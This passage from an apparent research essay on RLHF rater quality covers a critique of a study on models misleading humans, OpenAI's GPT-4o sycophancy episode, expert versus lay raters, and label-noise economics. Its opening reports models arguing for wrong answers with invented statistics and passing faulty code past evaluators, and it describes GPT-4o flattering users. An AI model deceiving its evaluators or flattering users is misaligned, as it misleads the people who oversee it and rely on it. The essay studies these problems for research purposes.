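The evaluators put in as much effort after RLHF as before. They used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the programs. But the model had become better at arguing for wrong answers, using invented statistics, selective quotation and more consistent reasoning. In programming, evaluators relied on a few simple tests of their own. The trained model's faulty programs often passed all of these tests, and its code was also harder to read.

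Later work has undermined much of the question-answering result. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that the reward model never saw the passage. The policy saw only the beginning of it, and by their estimate 86 to 88 per cent of examples did not contain enough of the text to settle the question. A model without the text it needs can learn to sound right but not to be right. They reran the version based on Chatbot Arena with a newer model, the full passage and room to reason, and accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. In the original setup it had stayed near 50. When they withheld the missing text again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance and did not fall, so the missing text may not explain everything. They reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the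 human evaluations.

Wen and colleagues' reply appears in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They say that RLHF software commonly cuts long texts, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check long sources. The second point is fair for raters, because a person who skips the passage can reward only plausibility. But it does not justify hiding the passage from the policy, which meant the model had little to learn except persuasion. The figures for the two question-answering setups are therefore a poor estimate of what ordinary RLHF does. The programming result is more reliable. Roughly a third of the programming problems were cut short, but the critics would be surprised if the faults they found explained most of the effect.

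The error rates from before RLHF do not depend on the disputed training. Experienced readers with the passage in front of them and money at stake were wrong about 41 to 43 per cent of the time on a choice between two answers, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A developer who gives general raters a long source and three minutes gets labels only slightly better than chance. More time might help as much as more expertise, but Wen and colleagues varied neither.

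### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI found that users' approval conflicted with its own testers' judgement in a product with 500 million weekly users. On 25 April 2025 it finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

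In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback, which had produced answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". According to its longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

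Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. But some of its expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which OpenAI had not asked them to look for and none of its launch evaluations measured. OpenAI launched the model because users had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

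In Coyne's terms, the users supplied evidence about preferences, while the testers extended the designers' judgement. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for its models, explicitly discourages sycophancy. Whether the update complied was therefore a question of company policy, which user approval could not settle.

The episode did not compare experts with a general crowd of raters, so it cannot show that experts rate better. The thumbs data came from unpaid, untrained people reacting to their own conversations, whereas a paid rater usually compares two answers to someone else's prompt under written instructions. Chandna and colleagues likewise call feedback from annotators "importantly different from user feedback". The expert testers were experienced model designers who knew the Model Spec well, and OpenAI did not present them as specialists in medicine or law. The company also did not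 publish figures that separate the effect of the thumbs data from that of the other changes. The episode fits the conjecture that people reward agreement more when they label answers to their own prompts, but cannot confirm it.

OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy to its pre-launch evaluations and promising to block a launch over qualitative warnings even when an A/B test looks good. It still considered users' ratings informative, writing that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

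## What domain experts contribute and where they disagree

A pharmacist or a lawyer knows more than a general rater about prompts in their field, so they can catch a false claim that sounds right, notice a dangerous omission, and judge whether an answer meets their profession's standards. The testers who had doubts about GPT-4o had a similar advantage over the users who liked it, but what they knew better was OpenAI's rules for its models.

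Omissions are especially hard for a general rater to catch, because an answer can leave out something important even when every sentence in it agrees with a good source. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) tested AI systems on 100 cases in which a primary-care doctor consults a specialist, and on 1,000 variations of them. A panel of 29 physicians made 12,747 judgements about whether particular actions would help or harm the patient, and the researchers also measured the harm of doing nothing. According to the summary in *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026), AI recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6 per cent of cases, and more than 80 per cent of the severe errors were omissions.

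Professional standards also affect which of two correct answers is better. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, give the example of whether jurors must be excused after seeing pretrial publicity. "No" is correct, but a better answer adds that a judge can usually deal with any prejudice by giving the jury directions. In their scheme, a legal answer is complete only if it contains the rule, condition or exception needed to justify its conclusion. If the documents supplied don't settle the question, the best response is to decline to answer.

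### Turning expertise into a rubric

A choice between two answers records very little of an expert's knowledge because it leaves out the expert's reasons. Experts can also rewrite a faulty passage, explain the fault in a critique, or write a rubric.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary-care practitioners helped revise ChatGPT's responses to people in distress. Each did one or more of four jobs: writing ideal replies, analysing the models' replies, rating their safety and advising on the general approach. Psychiatrists and psychologists then reviewed more than 1,800 replies and found 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesirable ones from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. OpenAI did not separate the effects of the four jobs, so the result doesn't show which of them another developer should pay for.

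HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 evaluation of medical answers, uses rubrics written by physicians. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and a grader decides only whether the answer meets it. The table applies an invented rubric of this kind to the two answers about paracetamol syrup.

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the right dose in milligrams for the child's weight | +8 | met | not met |
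| Warns that syrups come in different strengths | +7 | met | not met |
| Gives a volume without the strength it applies to | −10 | not met | met |
| Tells the parent how much to pour | +5 | not met | met |
| Total, out of a possible 20 | | 15 | −5 |

Writing the third criterion requires a pharmacist's knowledge, but almost anyone can apply it. A rater can see in seconds that answer B gives the dose in millilitres without stating the syrup's strength, even if the rater doesn't know that the same volume of a syrup twice as strong contains twice the dose. The pharmacist spends a few minutes writing a criterion that raters can use on every answer to that question, whereas a pharmacist's preference label covers only one pair of answers.

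Some evidence suggests that people without clinical training can apply criteria that clinicians helped to write. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), researchers worked with psychologists and psychiatrists on criteria for replies to users with symptoms of psychosis. Raters who were not domain experts applied the criteria with substantial agreement. This agreement does not show that their ratings were correct, and the researchers plan to use domain experts as raters in future work.

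AI judges can apply physicians' criteria too. According to *Health-SCORE* (2026), OpenAI compared GPT-4.1 with physicians on HealthBench. The model agreed with physicians at least as well as the average physician did in five of seven themes, and never ranked in the bottom third. AI judges seem less reliable when they score broader qualities. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) found that their ratings of mental-health replies broadly tracked human experts' ratings but were inflated. *CQA-Eval* (2025) cites one study in which experts agreed with GPT-4o on the correctness of clinical answers 75 per cent of the time, and another that found much lower agreement in dietetics and mental health.

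### How often physicians agree

Matching the average physician is a modest standard, because physicians often disagree. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians. Each judgement recorded whether an answer met one criterion, and usually two physicians judged the same answer against the same criterion. They disagreed in 22.5 per cent of cases.

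The physicians agreed 77.5 per cent of the time, but much of that agreement could arise by chance because they marked criteria as met 77 per cent of the time. Two people who ticked "met" at random at that rate would agree in about 65 per cent of cases (0.77² + 0.23²). Kappa is therefore roughly (0.775 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646), or 0.36. OpenAI reports similar raw agreement, 71 to 77 per cent, among the clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies to people in distress as desirable or undesirable.

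Little of the disagreement in HealthBench came from unusually harsh or lenient physicians. Differences between individual physicians accounted for 2.4 per cent of the variation in judgements, and removing seven outliers' votes reduced the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Missing information mattered more. In a separate exercise, physicians had sorted prompts by whether they contained uncertainty and whether more information could resolve it.

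| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases in which physicians split |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical ambiguity | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

A likely reason is that physicians can agree that an answer should admit real medical uncertainty, but have to imagine the patient's age or other medicines when the prompt leaves them out. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) similarly found that two psychiatrists reading case notes disagreed mostly about whether a note contained enough information. A developer can therefore reduce some disagreement by adding the missing details to a prompt, which is cheaper than paying for more opinions. The gain may be small, since the type of uncertainty explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in whether physicians disagreed.

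Some of the remaining disagreement probably arises because individual physicians don't always judge the same case the same way. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked at the same breast biopsies twice. For slides with abnormal but not clearly cancerous cells, they repeated their own diagnosis only 53 per cent of the time. No physician graded the same HealthBench case twice, so nobody can say how much of the disagreement in HealthBench comes from this inconsistency.

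### Three psychiatrists and one rubric

Individual experts differed much more in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), in which three psychiatrists scored broad qualities such as empathy. After a 90-minute practice session with the scales, each psychiatrist rated 360 answers from four language models, scoring eight qualities from 1 to 5. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures agreement as roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the answers. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight qualities, and values below 0.40 conventionally count as poor.

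The three psychiatrists disagreed most about answers where a mistake could do the most harm. Their ratings differed from the mean of the three by an average of 0.60 points when an answer might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.46 points for answers about ADHD.

Agreement was lowest on "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", meaning how clearly an answer sets out the limits of an AI system. One psychiatrist gave a high score only if the answer reminded the user that it came from an AI, not a professional. Few answers did, and this psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 a 2. A colleague was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. This colleague gave 170 answers a 4, and the stricter psychiatrist gave 163 of those a 2.

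In interviews, the three psychiatrists described different priorities. One asked first whether an answer could hurt someone. Another worried that a safe but cold answer would make a person close the chat and never seek help. The strictest wanted answers to take account of the user's culture and circumstances. Jafari and colleagues argue that an average of their scores represents nobody's clinical judgement.

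The low ICCs overstate the problem for a developer who collects preference pairs. The study's version of the ICC counts it as disagreement when one psychiatrist scores every answer a point lower, but that would not change which of two answers the psychiatrist prefers. The researchers did not collect pairwise choices, so we don't know how often these psychiatrists would disagree on them. The paper is also inconsistent about whether a high score on its harm scales means safe or dangerous, so its claim that the strictest psychiatrist saw the most harm is doubtful. The researchers chose the three psychiatrists for their different backgrounds, and the study shows that such conflicts exist but not how common they are.

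A better rubric could remove part of the conflict over boundaries. A developer could replace the 1-to-5 scale with questions about whether the answer states that it comes from an AI and whether it suggests professional help. The two psychiatrists would probably agree on both. They would still disagree about whether the reminder is necessary, but that is a decision about how the product should behave, and the developer can make it openly instead of averaging the ratings. HealthBench's yes-or-no criteria may be one reason individual physicians differed so little there, though the two studies differ in many other ways.

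Even within mental health, agreement depends on what experts judge. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 emotional-support replies. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.80 for soothing, 0.69 for reframing and 0.40 for endorsing. With so few replies, the true value for endorsing could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64.

### Seniority and specialty

Experts with the same job title can disagree enough to reverse a reward model's preference. *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (2025) asked eye doctors to choose between an answer from AMIE, a medical AI system, and one from the doctor who wrote the case, without knowing which was which. Consultants chose AMIE's answer 36 per cent of the time, fellows 55 per cent and residents, the least experienced, 67 per cent. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward for AMIE's answers would be 0.58 lower than for the doctors'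 answers based on the consultants' choices, but 0.71 higher based on the residents'. A developer who records only "ophthalmologist" for each rater could not tell whether seniority explains a conflict between two batches of labels.

Expertise can also be narrower than a credential suggests. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research on medical reasoning which found that a physician's performance on one case does not predict performance on the next. They found no sign that physicians disagreed less within their own specialty, but the test was weak because they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that person had graded. It also measured agreement, and physicians working outside their specialty can agree on a wrong answer. The result therefore doesn't justify ignoring specialty when assigning questions to physicians.

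### Patients and clinicians on the same conversations

Patients may value different things in medical answers than clinicians do. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) tested AI agents that help patients prepare for a doctor's appointment. Patients rated their satisfaction and how ready they felt, and clinicians graded the quality of the same conversations. After correction for the number of comparisons, neither patient rating was significantly associated with the clinicians' grades. The study may have missed a weak relationship, but the patients' ratings and the clinicians' grades were clearly poor substitutes for each other.

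Interviews and ratings in *Between Knowledge and Care* (2026), a study of AI advice for type 2 diabetes, suggest why patients and physicians might disagree about an answer. Patients compared AI with having no information, while physicians compared it with adequate clinical care. An answer that explains a blood-sugar reading in plain words could easily please a patient who had no information before and disappoint a physician who sees that it ignores the patient's other illnesses. The two groups did not judge the same answers, however, so we can't tell from the study how often they would have chosen differently.

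*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) sensibly divides the rating between experts and lay people. Five physicians and ten lay people read the same answers to 30 health questions from an online forum. The physicians rated accuracy, completeness, urgency and potential harm, while the lay readers rated how easy the answers were to understand, act on and trust. The trust ratings are questionable, because confident wording can lead readers to trust a wrong answer.

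### Trained writers and general readers

Literary prose can't be marked wrong the way some medical answers can, yet trained readers and general readers can still disagree about it consistently. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared 28 readers from graduate writing programmes with 516 college-educated general readers. Both groups chose between two passages of up to 450 words that imitated a well-known author, one by a trained writer and one by a language model, without knowing which was which.

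The models first worked from instructions and sample passages. For writing quality, the reported odds ratio was 0.13 among trained readers and 1.82 among general readers, where values above 1 favour AI. This ratio is the odds that a reader picks the AI passage divided by the odds that the reader picks the human one. Because readers choose between two passages, these odds are inverses of each other, so the odds of picking the AI passage are the square root of the ratio. Trained readers therefore picked the AI passage about 27 per cent of the time (odds of 0.36), and general readers picked it about 57 per cent of the time (odds of 1.35). A reward model fitted to the trained readers' choices would on average score the AI passages 1.02 lower than the human ones, while one fitted to the general readers' choices would score them 0.30 higher.

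The reasons readers gave suggest that trained writers and general readers were looking for different things. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) collected written explanations from the 28 trained writers and 131 general readers. General readers praised writing that flowed and was easy to follow, while trained writers discussed the narrator's voice, the imagery and how particular sentences worked. In one pair of passages, a trained writer liked the passage whose odd narrative voice and internet slang made the character believable. A general reader had to reread that passage and preferred the other, simpler one.

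Trained readers also agreed with each other more than general readers did, with a kappa of 0.41 for writing quality compared with 0.08. This may reflect shared taste rather than better judgement, since all 28 lived in the United States and nearly all came from master's programmes in writing. They had also written the human passages, though nobody judged their own. Chakrabarty and colleagues expected low agreement among general readers because tastes vary.

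After the researchers trained a model further on an author's complete works, trained readers chose its passages for quality 58 per cent of the time, and general readers 70 per cent, so the trained readers had not been objecting to AI as such. The researchers attribute part of the change to clichés. Trained readers had marked down the earlier passages for their recognisably artificial style, but general readers had not. General readers' labels alone could therefore teach a model to write smooth prose full of clichés, which is a fault if the developer wants to please trained readers.

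### Legal answers and code

Franzone and colleagues used expert-written legal questions but had AI, rather than experts, judge the answers. The 100 questions covered the criminal law of Victoria, Australia, and each came with a supporting passage and a reference answer. Four language models wrote 2,400 answers from retrieved documents, which in half the cases did not include the supporting passage. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, checked each answer for faithfulness to the documents, and for correctness and completeness against the reference answer. A fixed rule turned its labels into 1,220 preference pairs, preferring a refusal when the documents were insufficient.

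Pairs built from other AI judges' labels had the same winner 91.7 per cent of the time and the opposite winner 1.2 per cent. The researchers acknowledge that this agreement does not replace validation by legal experts, because AI judges can share a misreading of the law.

The legal pairs used expert-written material, but length, a familiar shortcut, still interfered with learning which answers the documents supported, because refusals tend to be short and substantive answers long. Training on the original legal pairs raised one model's accuracy at picking the better answer only from 59.3 to 61.9 per cent, where guessing gives 50. General pairs about using documents, with no legal content, raised it to 67.6 per cent. When the researchers rewrote answers in the legal pairs to make their lengths similar, accuracy rose to 81.8 per cent, so for this model the way the pairs were built mattered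 more than their subject.

Automated tests can check code, so programmers are most useful for finding faults that the tests miss. Some training in programming is not always enough to find these faults. The students in Wen and colleagues' programming task could run each program but still misjudged many. Practising programmers might have read the code more critically.

### When a prompt needs an expert

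To decide whether a type of prompt needs expert raters, a developer can ask if a careful general rater with a search engine could verify the answer in the time allowed. Prompts within one subject can differ, because even medicine and law include many facts that anyone can look up.

Verifying an answer includes checking for what it leaves out. A rater can confirm with a search that ibuprofen may raise blood pressure, but is much less likely to discover that the answer should also have mentioned kidney disease, unless they already know to look for it. An expert-written rubric can list what an answer should mention, so for many prompts the developer needs an expert to write the criteria and general raters to apply them.

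| Kind of prompt | What the rater must verify | Who should judge |
|---|---|---|
| The date a law took effect | One fact on an official page | General rater |
| A common medicine taken with another | Stated risks, and risks the answer should have mentioned | General rater with an expert's rubric |
| Whether a contract clause is enforceable | The right jurisdiction's law and its exceptions | Lawyer from that jurisdiction |
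| How to respond to someone with delusions | Likely effects on a person the rater cannot see | Clinicians, with their disagreements recorded |
| Which story opening is better | Nothing that a search could settle | Readers whose taste the developer wants to serve |

Before deciding whether to leave a kind of prompt to general raters, the developer can test them on 100 pairs for which several experts independently chose the same answer. The raters would have a search engine and the usual time limit. If their accuracy is close to that of other experts on the same pairs, the developer can leave that kind of prompt to them. A trial of this size is only a rough guide, since a measured accuracy of 85 per cent has a margin of error of about seven points either way. Pairs on which the experts agree are also likely to be easier than average.

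Raters who fail may need more time rather than more knowledge. This may have been true of the readers in Wen and colleagues' study, who had three minutes for a long passage. The developer should repeat the trial with a longer limit before hiring specialists, who may do badly in three minutes too. Experts also cannot make up for essential facts missing from the prompt. If a parent asks for a dose without giving the child's weight, even a pharmacist cannot confirm the number. The developer should add the weight to the prompt or have raters check whether the answer asks for it.

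## How many raters of each kind to pay for

A trial on 100 pairs can show that general raters are less accurate than experts on some kind of prompt, but not that experts are better value. General labels are cheap enough that a developer can buy many of them and let their errors partly cancel out. The number of labels needed rises steeply as their accuracy falls towards 50 per cent, the level of guessing.

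### Why errors make labels expensive

Suppose every pair has a correct answer, and a developer wants to find the better of two reward models. One picks the wrong answer in 10 per cent of pairs and the other in 20 per cent, so perfect labels would show a gap of 10 points. If the raters' label accuracy, p, is 0.90, the better model disagrees with the labels on 18 per cent of pairs and the worse one on 26 per cent, a gap of 8 points. The gap falls to 4 points at p = 0.70 (34 and 38 per cent) and to 1 point at p = 0.55 (46 and 47 per cent).

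If a rater labels each comparison correctly with probability p, the gap that appears in the labels is the true gap multiplied by 2p − 1. Chance variation shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels, so a gap half as large takes four times as many labels to detect. The number of labels needed to learn equally well therefore grows roughly as 1/(2p − 1)².

Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, sets out the formal result, which goes back to work by Angluin and Laird in 1988. A learner has N candidate rules and picks the one that contradicts the labels least often. To have a probability of at least 1 − δ of picking a rule that is wrong on less than a fraction ε of items, it is enough to have

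labels = 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε² (2p − 1)²)

The theorem assumes that one of the candidate rules is exactly right, that the items are a random sample, that raters are right more often than not, and that their errors are independent and equally likely on every item. Real raters violate independence most seriously, because they tend to make the same mistakes. The theorem gives a sufficient number of labels, which may be more than necessary. But *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves that the factor of 1/(2p − 1)² applies even to a learner with a quantum computer, so a better training method would not remove it.

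Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derive the same factor for preference pairs. They alter the DPO loss so that the effect of randomly swapped labels cancels out on average. Their proof assumes a known swap rate, a simplified policy and a starting model that writes sufficiently varied answers.

They also tested the method on film reviews, swapping each label in a training set of 10,000 pairs with a probability of 40 per cent. By the formula, such labels are worth a twenty-fifth as much as clean ones. Yet the altered method produced reviews that scored 0.99 for positive sentiment, the same as ordinary DPO with clean labels. Ordinary DPO scored 0.88 with the swapped labels. The task was probably easy and needed far fewer than 10,000 pairs. The formula can guide spending only while more labels would still improve the model.

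### The break-even accuracy

Suppose a general label costs $2, an expert label costs $20, and experts label correctly 90% of the time. These prices and accuracies are invented. An expert label is then worth (2 × 0.90 − 1)² = 0.64 of a perfect label. The table shows what general labels are worth at different accuracies.

| Accuracy of general raters | Worth of one label, in perfect labels | General labels that match one expert label | Their cost | Worth of $20,000 of general labels |
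|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.36 | 1.8 | $3.56 | 3,600 |
| 0.70 | 0.16 | 4 | $8 | 1,600 |
| 0.63 | 0.064 | 10 | $20 | 640 |
| 0.60 | 0.04 | 16 | $32 | 400 |
| 0.55 | 0.01 | 64 | $128 | 100 |

The same $20,000 would buy 1,000 expert labels, worth 640 perfect ones. General raters are therefore the better purchase above an accuracy of about 0.63, and experts below it. For other prices, the break-even accuracy is

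1/2 + (expert accuracy − 1/2) × √(general price / expert price)

Because of the square root, the break-even accuracy is not very sensitive to prices. Halving the expert price to $10 raises it only to 0.68. At the original $20, it falls to 0.59 if experts are right just 80 per cent of the time. Hourly pay rates are only a starting point for the price ratio, because the price of a usable label should include recruitment, checking and discarded work, and experts may take longer over each pair.

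The calculation fails for raters who are wrong more often than right. At an accuracy of 0.45, (2p − 1)² is 0.01, the same as at 0.55, but labels from the 0.45 raters train the reward model toward the wrong answer, and buying more of them makes the model worse.

For any one kind of prompt, it is most efficient to spend the whole labelling budget on whichever group gives more value per dollar. A mixed pool makes sense because that group differs between kinds of prompt. Suppose a developer wants the equivalent of 1,000 perfect labels on common medicines, where general raters score 0.70, and the same on contract clauses, where they score 0.55. The cheapest plan buys 6,250 general labels on medicines for $12,500 and about 1,560 expert labels on contracts for $31,250. Experts then supply 20 per cent of the labels and receive 71 per cent of the money. Using experts for everything would cost $62,500,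 and using general raters for everything would cost $212,500. The best share of expert labels depends on the mix of prompts and the accuracy of the general raters, so no fixed percentage can suit every project.

### What a majority vote adds

A developer can also have several raters judge the same pair and keep the majority's choice. This helps only if the raters err independently and are right more often than not. If five such raters are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 84% of the time. If each is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right 41% of the time.

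Voting is an expensive way to match an expert on a single pair. For a majority vote to be right 90 per cent of the time, it takes nine raters with an accuracy of 0.70, at a total of $18, or about 160 raters with an accuracy of 0.55, at more than $300. The smaller numbers in the table, 4 and 64, apply to training on many pairs, where a reward model can combine information from similar prompts. They do not mean that four general raters can replace an expert in setting the answer to a gold item.

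### Errors that raters share

Votes and large datasets cancel errors only if raters make different ones. The liking for long answers is an error that many raters share.

Suppose the longer answer is correct in half of all pairs, and raters are right 95 per cent of the time on those pairs but only 45 per cent of the time when the shorter answer is correct. Their overall accuracy is still 70 per cent.

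| | Longer answer is correct | Shorter answer is correct | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 95% | 45% | 70% |
| Majority of 5 | 99.9% | 41% | 70% |
| Majority of 101 | 100% | 16% | 58% |

When raters share a mistaken preference, five votes cost five times as much as one and add almost no accuracy. A majority of 101 votes is less accurate than a single vote, because it reproduces the shared mistake more reliably than one rater does.

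Training on single labels has the same problem. Diochnos shows that random errors shrink the differences in how often candidate rules contradict the labels but never change the rules' order, so the best rule still contradicts the fewest. Errors that raters share can change that order. In this example, a reward model that always picked the correct answer would match 70 per cent of the labels. One that always picked the longer answer would match 75 per cent, although it would be right only half the time, so buying more labels would make the developer more confident in the wrong rule.

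A developer can fix this by making the two answers in a pair similar in length, as Franzone and colleagues did with their legal pairs, or by sending experts the pairs in which a short answer competes with a long one. Adding a single expert to a vote doesn't help much. *Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers* (2021) describes how two inaccurate workers who agree with each other usually outvote one highly accurate worker. In the same way, two laypeople who share a misconception about a drug will outvote a pharmacist.

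### Several labels on one pair, or one label on several

Even when errors are independent, a developer who can get new pairs cheaply should usually collect one label per pair rather than several labels on the same pair. At an accuracy of 0.70, five labels on five different pairs are together worth 0.80 of a perfect label, while a majority vote of five labels on one pair has an accuracy of 0.84 and is worth 0.45.

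Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017) reached a similar conclusion for image classification in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*. Under their theory, one label per item is best on a fixed budget once workers are right at least 82.5 per cent of the time, but in their experiments it was best at much lower accuracies. One label per image gave the best results when they simulated workers of whom only about a fifth were reliable and the rest guessed among ten categories. It also did best with real crowdsourced labels for photographs, when they compared one to seven labels per photograph on a budget of 35,000 annotations.

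These results depend on the training method, which estimated each worker's accuracy by comparing their labels with the model's predictions. With an older method that could estimate accuracy only from repeated labels, going from one label per image to five improved the results. The lower thresholds may not hold for a developer who trains on raw labels without estimating workers' accuracy.

Khetan and colleagues also assume that new items cost almost nothing. Preference pairs are cheap if users supply the prompts and a model writes the answers, but not if a lawyer has to write each prompt. At the invented prices, and with general raters at 0.70, a majority of three is better value than single labels once a new pair costs more than about $1.94, roughly the price of one label. New pairs can also stop being useful. *Drawing the Same Bounding Box Twice?* (2023) studied the marking of objects in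 images and found that adding more images to one dataset soon helped little. After that, spending part of the budget on repeated labels reduced performance by almost nothing.

A developer who collects several labels for a pair can train on all of them or only on the majority's choice. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) compares the two mathematically. In its standard case, the variance of the trained model's error falls in proportion to the number of labels per item if the developer keeps them all, but only with the square root of that number if the developer keeps just the majority's choice. Ignoring constant factors, nine labels per item would reduce the variance about ninefold with all the labels and threefold with the majority's choice. Majority voting discards information because it records a 5–4 split and a 9–0 split as the same label.

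Majority voting also exaggerates the raters' confidence. If 70 per cent of raters would choose answer A, the Bradley-Terry score gap is 0.85. When five raters vote and the majority decides, A wins 84 per cent of the time and the gap becomes 1.64. At β = 0.5, the factor by which training multiplies the odds of A rises from about 5 to 26. Cheng and colleagues found similar overconfidence in experiments on two real datasets and one partly simulated one, and the models trained on majority labels also made more classification errors.

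Their theory gives one reason to use majority votes. Training on every label works best when the formula that turns scores into choices describes the raters correctly. When it doesn't, collecting more labels per item eventually stops improving a model trained on every label, but keeps slowly improving one trained on majority votes. This result assumes that all raters share the same underlying standard and differ only in how noisily they apply it, so it gives no reason to expect majority votes to correct a shared preference for longer answers. The safest course for preference data is to store every rater's choice, because the developer can compute the majority later but cannot recover the individual choices from it.

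### A pilot with both groups

The break-even calculation is only as accurate as the estimate of p, so a developer needs to measure both groups before buying labels in bulk. In a pilot, general raters and experts judge the same pairs, drawn at random from one kind of prompt, under the conditions of the real project. The correct answers should come from a source independent of the pilot raters, such as published dosing tables or a separate panel of specialists. If the experts being tested also set the correct answers, their accuracy will look too high. Many raters should each label a few pairs, because results from only three people would mostly reflect those individuals rather than their group.

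The sample has to be fairly large. Cai and Li suggest that engineers or language experts could label "a few tens of samples" to estimate how often a stronger model beats a weaker one. That is too few for a decision about prices, since a measured accuracy of 0.70 on 50 pairs has a margin of error of 13 points. Even with 200 pairs, a measured accuracy of 0.63 is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from 0.56 to 0.70, so it could take anywhere from 4 to 44 general labels to match one expert label.

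When the estimate is that close to the break-even point, experts are the safer choice. If general raters' true accuracy is 0.56, a developer who chose them would pay $89 for what an expert provides for $20, whereas choosing experts when that accuracy is 0.70 would mean paying $20 instead of $8.

When nobody can supply the correct answers in advance, the developer can estimate raters' accuracy from how often they agree, provided that they err independently. If two raters both have accuracy *p* and agree on a share *a* of pairs, then (2*p* − 1)² = 2*a* − 1. For raters from different groups, 2*a* − 1 equals the product of the two groups' values of 2*p* − 1. For example, if two experts agree on 82 per cent of pairs, (2*p* − 1)² is 0.64 and their accuracy is 0.90. If general raters agree with experts on 66 per cent of pairs, the general raters' value of 2*p* − 1 is 0.32/0.80, or 0.40, and their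 accuracy is 0.70.

Having two general raters also judge each pair helps detect shared errors. The raters who liked long answers would agree with each other on 70.5 per cent of pairs, which suggests an accuracy of 0.82, but their agreement with experts would still suggest 0.70. A gap like this suggests that general raters share a mistake that experts don't make. The check cannot reveal a mistake that both groups make, or one that only experts share. With 200 pairs and two labels from each group, it would cost $8,800 at the invented prices, so it makes sense only before a much larger purchase.

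A developer who already has a trained reward model can instead estimate the raters' accuracy from the share of new labels that the model matches. If errors are random, this is a minimum estimate, because the model's own mistakes can only lower it. But errors that the model shares with the raters make the estimate too high as well. The model that always picked the longer answer, for example, matched 75 per cent of labels from raters who were right 70 per cent of the time.

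### When there is no correct answer

This arithmetic applies only to pairs with a correct choice. If 55 of 100 parents prefer the warmer of two sound answers about a fever, their label accuracy is not 0.55, because the other 45 have made no mistake. A developer who put 0.55 into the formula would conclude that one pharmacist is worth 64 parents and pay for expert opinions when the question is what parents prefer.

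The developer then needs to plan how many different people to recruit. To estimate, within five percentage points, the share of parents who prefer one answer, it needs about 385 parents chosen at random. Ten labels each from 40 parents would be a poor substitute, because they would mostly show what those 40 people like. If the developer wants the same precision for parents who find reading difficult, it needs about 385 of them too.

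The same applies to experts when they disagree about priorities rather than facts. The three psychiatrists who scored answers for Jafari and colleagues wanted different things from a good reply. A developer who wants to know how common each view is among psychiatrists needs a large enough sample of them to estimate it.

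## Recruiting, instructing and retraining raters

A sample of 385 parents or a panel of psychiatrists is useful only if its members understand the question. *Locating Risk* (2025) describes how crowdwork platforms keep tasks quick and cheap by giving workers minimal context and little or no training, so a developer who wants raters to have more of either has to provide it. Developers usually begin with a screening test, followed by a written guide with worked cases and a practice round. They then mix gold items into the real work, give feedback, continue monitoring raters, and remove only those who don't improve.

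### Two pools from 2022

Two of the fullest accounts of how large AI companies chose their raters came from OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2022. The two companies took nearly opposite approaches, and later projects have borrowed from both.

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance platform Upwork and the supplier Scale AI. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) lists four selection criteria. The first two were agreement with researchers on flagging sensitive text and on ranking answers to the same prompt. The third was the quality of candidates' replies to sensitive prompts, which researchers graded from 1 to 7. The fourth was the range of topics and cultural groups for which candidates felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI asked about this because it wanted a varied team but could not legally hire by demographic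 group. It looked for about 75 per cent agreement on flagging and ranking and a grade of 6 for writing, but these cutoffs were soft and the final choice was subjective.

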